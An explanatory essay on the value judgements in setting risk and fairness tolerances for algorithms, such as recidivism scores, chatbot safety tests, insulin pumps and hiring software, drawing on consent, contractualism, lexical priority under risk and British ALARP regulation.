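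Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, applies the argument to machine learning, particularly software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that designing such a system involves trade-offs that reflect values, and that the consequences can differ between groups. One of his cases is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program, although the company kept its method secret.

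For COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, somebody had to decide what counted as reoffending, over what period, and which scores to label high. The choice of which measure to make equal across racial groups also mattered. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true when recorded rates of reoffending differ between the groups. A judge who reads a score did not choose between these ideas of fairness.

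### Whether a user-set δ divides the work as Jeffrey wanted

An algorithm that lets users set δ resembles Jeffrey's proposal. The designer handles the statistics without guessing the stakes of every application, and the physician and the veterinarian can choose different values.

But the algorithm still either accepts a model or returns No Solution Found, and the user doesn't learn whether the result was close. On Jeffrey's view, the user would instead receive something more like the measured harm, with upper bounds at several confidence levels. A designer could display those figures, but a user who then adjusted δ in response would have to accept the weaker guarantee that e-values provide.

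The designer also makes choices that can matter more than δ. Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 4,000 labelled answers, with a limit of 5% harmful and δ at 10%. The labellers find 100 clearly harmful answers and 150 borderline ones. If they are told to count borderline answers as safe, the measured rate is 2.5% and the chatbot passes, but if they are told to count them as harmful, the rate is 6.25% and it fails. Whoever wrote the labelling instructions has therefore decided whether people will use this chatbot. Tightening δ to 1% would not change either result, because it would widen the margin for error by only 0.7 percentage points.

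Choosing the range of settings is also a moral judgement. The lowest blood sugar target that Omnipod pumps allow, 100 mg/dL, may well be wise, but it puts the company's view of low blood sugar ahead of the user's.

Rudner thought scientists could become more objective by stating exactly which value judgements they had made. A designer could do this by publishing the labelling instructions and reporting the result twice, once with the borderline cases counted as harmful and once with them counted as harmless. The user would then know when the result depended on somebody else's judgement.

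This still leaves open why the user's judgement should count. Jeffrey gives the decision to whoever acts on the probability, who in his example is a physician vaccinating a child. That is reasonable when the alternative is a scientist who doesn't know what the vaccine is for, but the child's parents might weigh the danger differently from the physician.

### Consent

When a woman with diabetes lowers her own glucose target, both the harm and the benefit are mainly hers. If she understands roughly how much of each to expect, her consent is a good justification for her choice. But her consent doesn't cover other people, who may die if her blood sugar drops while she is driving. This is why British drivers can lose their licences after repeated severe lows. Consent also doesn't apply in the same way when a parent sets the target for a small child.

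Consent does much less to justify the limit when an employer sets how much more often hiring software may overlook qualified women than qualified men. An applicant asked to agree to automated screening can refuse only by giving up her chance at the job. She seldom knows how large the permitted gap is, and she can't tell afterwards whether it kept her from getting an interview. The employer also couldn't give every applicant a veto, because applicants would block one another's preferred limits.

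So the employer can't claim the same authority to set the limit that a patient has. But the lack of consent doesn't determine what the limit should be, and every hiring method overlooks some good people who never agreed to it.

### A fair share of the risks and benefits

Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable, even without that person's individual consent, if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can meet this criterion. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly all of them gain from being able to travel, and the danger does not always fall on the same person.

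The patient who sets her own target easily meets the criterion. Whether the employer does largely depends on what the software replaces. If human recruiters overlooked qualified women even more often, women gain from the change, and that counts in the software's favour. But the remaining gap still disadvantages women. If fifty employers buy the same product, women lose a little at each one, and the arrangement gives them no matching advantage elsewhere. The same number of errors would be easier to defend if they fell on different people at different employers.

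The main weakness of Hansson's criterion is that it is hard to turn into a tolerance. Nobody can add up everything a person gains and loses from a whole society's risks, and people disagree about what is equitable. An employer could use the criterion to find out who keeps losing, but would still need another way to decide how much loss is too much.

### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

Contractualists, who mostly follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. They compare objections one person at a time, so trivial gains to millions of people can't add up to outweigh a large loss to one. When a policy imposes a risk, they have to decide how strong an objection is before anyone knows who will suffer.

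Johann Frick's 2015 article *Contractualism and Social Risk* describes a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of staying completely healthy, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the vaccine fails and the child dies. Each child has good reason to prefer the second vaccine, since a small risk of death seems better than certain paralysis of a leg. Nobody has a strong objection to it when it is judged by each child's prospects beforehand, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view.

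But about 1,000 children will die. On the *ex post* view, which considers the losses people will actually suffer, each of those deaths is a stronger objection than anyone's paralysed leg, so the government should choose the first vaccine. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if a principle is certain to kill somebody, that person's objection should have its full weight even if nobody yet knows who it will be.

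Frick defends the ex ante view, but critics ask what happens when the people who would lose out can be identified. If a blood test could identify the 1,000 children whom the second vaccine won't protect, those children would have no reason to accept it. The choice would then depend on whether anyone had run the test, and an official who wanted the second vaccine would have a reason not to run it. The same problem could arise with insulin, because a better model of how people respond would identify in advance the patients whom a new setting will harm. The ex post view also has a serious problem. Any busy road will eventually kill someone, and no single traveller's convenience matters as much as a life, so a strict version of the view would forbid the road.

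For one patient choosing her own glucose target, the two views hardly differ, since no one else's interests compete with hers. They differ more when a company picks the default target for tens of thousands of users. On the ex ante view, the company asks whether the target is a good bet for each user, whereas on the ex post view it has to compare the worst outcomes on each side, such as a coma from low blood sugar and blindness after years of high blood sugar.

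Suppose 1,000 qualified women apply to the employer, whose tolerance lets the software overlook qualified women at a rate 2 percentage points higher than qualified men. About 20 women lose an interview because of the gap. Unlike the children with the vaccine, the applicants don't start with equal odds, and the women know beforehand that theirs are worse. So the women can object even on the ex ante view, which they couldn't do if the software's mistakes were equally likely to affect everyone.

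The size of the objection is harder to settle. Say that an interview is worth £2,000 to a candidate, and that the employer could close the gap for £5,000 by having staff read borderline applications:

| How the women's loss counts | Amount to compare with the £5,000 |
|---|---|
| One woman's prospects beforehand | £40 |
| One woman's actual loss | £2,000 |
| All 20 losses added together | £40,000 |

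If the employer is one person who pays the whole £5,000, neither contractualist comparison requires the change on these figures, although the women lose eight times as much in total. If a thousand shareholders pay £5 each, both comparisons require it. It seems odd that the permitted bias should depend on how many people own the company. A contractualist could plausibly reply that people can object to unequal treatment itself, apart from the money, but the employer would then need some other way to decide how large a gap is tolerable.

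### Two acts at 4% and a limit of 5%

Many people believe that no benefit can justify some wrongs, such as killing an innocent person. Safety constraints are similar, since the algorithm should reject any model that exceeds the limit, however accurate it is. Philosophers say that such a requirement has *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh it.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) explains why uncertainty makes lexical priority hard to apply. If any chance of doing the forbidden thing rules out an action, almost every action is forbidden, but if only certainty rules it out, the prohibition almost never applies. The obvious compromise is to rule out an action when its probability of doing the forbidden thing exceeds some limit.

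Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, showed what is wrong with the compromise. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them but not if he is innocent, and nobody is sure which is true. Suppose the rule allows at most a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. Now suppose there are two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening a different group, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is within the limit, whatever happens to the other. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

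1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%

so shooting both is forbidden. Two permissible acts, neither of which affects the other, together make an impermissible one. Smaller risks only postpone the problem:

| Risk from each act | Independent acts that fit within a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 51 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 5,100 |

Companies can use the same arithmetic to get around a fixed δ. If a firm submits two systems for approval separately, each with a 4% chance of breaking its limit, both pass. If it submitted them as one product, it would fail, even though the danger to the public is the same.

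### What each reply costs

One reply is to apply the limit to the whole series of acts, as a doctor does by dividing δ among a patient's planned insulin updates. This works well when somebody knows how many updates there will be. Huemer tests the reply on criminal courts, which continue to convict people indefinitely. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below one in 20,000, a thousandth of a 5% limit. After about 1,000 convictions, the total risk of having punished somebody innocent would pass 5%, and the court would have to stop convicting people.

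It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If all juries share one limit, each conviction raises the standard of proof for the next. If each juror has a separate limit, one who has already convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would need to be about 99% sure in her next trial, while a new juror beside her would need to be only 95% sure. A regulator who capped the total risk from all AI companies would face the same problem as juries sharing one limit, because earlier companies would have used most of the allowed risk before later ones arrived.

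Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, not collections of them. Each skier faces a 4% chance of being wronged, and neither faces a 7.84% chance, so shooting both would treat neither of them worse than the rule allows.

Huemer objects to limits of this kind with an extreme case. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier could end a just war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He could instead let a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Each resident faces a risk of exactly 10%, so the rule permits him to destroy a city but not to shoot the man. A safety limit stated only as a risk per person has the same defect in milder form, since it allows unlimited total harm as long as no one's risk exceeds the limit.

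Another option is to ignore very small risks altogether. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (not Michael Smith, Jackson's co-author) considers a doctor with three medicines for a dying patient, which have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of causing a fatal reaction. If a death is infinitely bad, all three are equally bad on average, because any fraction of infinity is infinite. Yet the doctor should obviously give the third. Smith would let decision-makers disregard a risk if the bad outcome would be abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough. This test may suit a doctor or a driver, who knows what normal looks like. It is harder to apply to a learned model, whose mistakes may have no explanation that anyone understands, and it doesn't produce a value for δ.

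The prohibition could also cover only intended harm, leaving accidental harm to be weighed in the ordinary way. But a university whose model underrates women doesn't intend to do so, and neither does a hospital whose classifier misses a tumour, so the prohibition wouldn't apply to most uses of machine learning. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, goes further and develops an ethics of duties that doesn't start by multiplying the values of outcomes by their probabilities. This removes the arithmetic that caused the trouble, but it doesn't supply the number that an algorithm requires.

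Huemer prefers to give up lexical priority. A wrong then has a large but finite weight W, and a chance p of committing it counts as p × W. Shooting each skier adds 4% of W, so shooting both adds 8%, and there is no threshold for the second shot to cross. However, a large enough benefit can then justify any wrong. A university could defend a very biased model if the model saved it enough money.

Weighing of this kind gives sensible answers in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor with three drugs for a skin complaint. One partially cures it, worth 90. Of the other two, one completely cures it, worth 100, and one kills the patient, at −100, but the doctor cannot tell them apart. Either of those two has an average value of zero, so she should give the partial cure, although she knows it isn't the best drug. According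 to the same entry, averages can give implausible weight to tiny chances of enormous outcomes such as human extinction, which is where the numbers are least reliable.

The per-person rule ignores how many people are at risk, while the cap on a whole series ignores how the risk is shared among them. Using both is harder to abuse than using either alone, provided the combined rule also states which acts, organisations and years it covers.

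### A ceiling with a duty to do better

British safety regulators use a scheme that joins fixed limits to weighing. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces, published its main account in 2001 as *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It suggests the following yearly risks of death for an individual:

| | Workers | Members of the public exposed to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in unusual circumstances | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
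| Tolerable only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

The ceiling is stricter for the public than for workers because workers get paid and have at least some choice about the job. The HSE also proposes limiting the total risk from a single industrial site to no more than a one-in-5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people or more.

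In the middle band, an organisation that meets the ceiling still has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This wording goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, an employer on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

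Suppose 100 workers each have a one-in-10,000 chance a year of dying in an accident with a machine that will last 20 years. The expected number of deaths is 0.2, so a guard that halved the risk would prevent 0.1 of a death. That is worth £200,000 if preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to that amount. If costs become grossly disproportionate only at three times the benefit, the employer has to buy the guard at any price up to £600,000. The HSE has not fixed this multiple. Its guidance mentions factors from a public inquiry into a nuclear power station: up to 3 for workers, and from 2 to 10 for the public, depending on the level of risk.

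The duty addresses part of the problem with the two skiers. A company that splits one product into two may get each below the ceiling, but it still has to justify the risk that remains in both. However, a risk can be split to fit under these ceilings as easily as under any other limit. Somebody who lives near two chemical plants could face a risk of nearly one in 10,000 from each.

Critics say the ceiling for workers is loose, since a risk of one in 1,000 a year adds up to about 4% over a 40-year career. Even coal miners and oil workers faced a risk of only about one in 9,000 when the HSE published the ceiling, so nearly all the protection comes from the vague duty. The European Commission took Britain to court, arguing that "reasonably practicable" let employers escape responsibilities under EU law, and lost in 2007. Economists object to the multiple, because £600,000 spent on the guard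 might prevent more deaths elsewhere. Others doubt the value placed on a life, which officials derived largely from a survey of 167 people in the 1990s.

If the scheme were applied to hiring software, a regulator rather than the employer would set the largest permitted gap. The employer would have to show that closing more of the gap would cost far too much for the good it did. On the earlier figures, the employer clearly could not show this, because spending £5,000 would spare 20 women a loss of £2,000 each. The variant of the grade-prediction algorithm that penalises bias even below the limit could automate some of this, with a penalty weight that reflects the chosen multiple.

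For the glucose target, the duty would fall on the pump's manufacturer. The patient could still choose any target in the range, and the company would have to keep improving the pump so that each target led to fewer episodes of low blood sugar. She has no obligation to minimise her own risk at the expense of everything else she cares about.

Regulators would still have to find the figures. The HSE could start from decades of records of how often people die at work and a rough official monetary value for preventing a death. There is no agreed value for preventing an unfair rejection, and an employer that chose its own figure could make almost any gap look too expensive to close.
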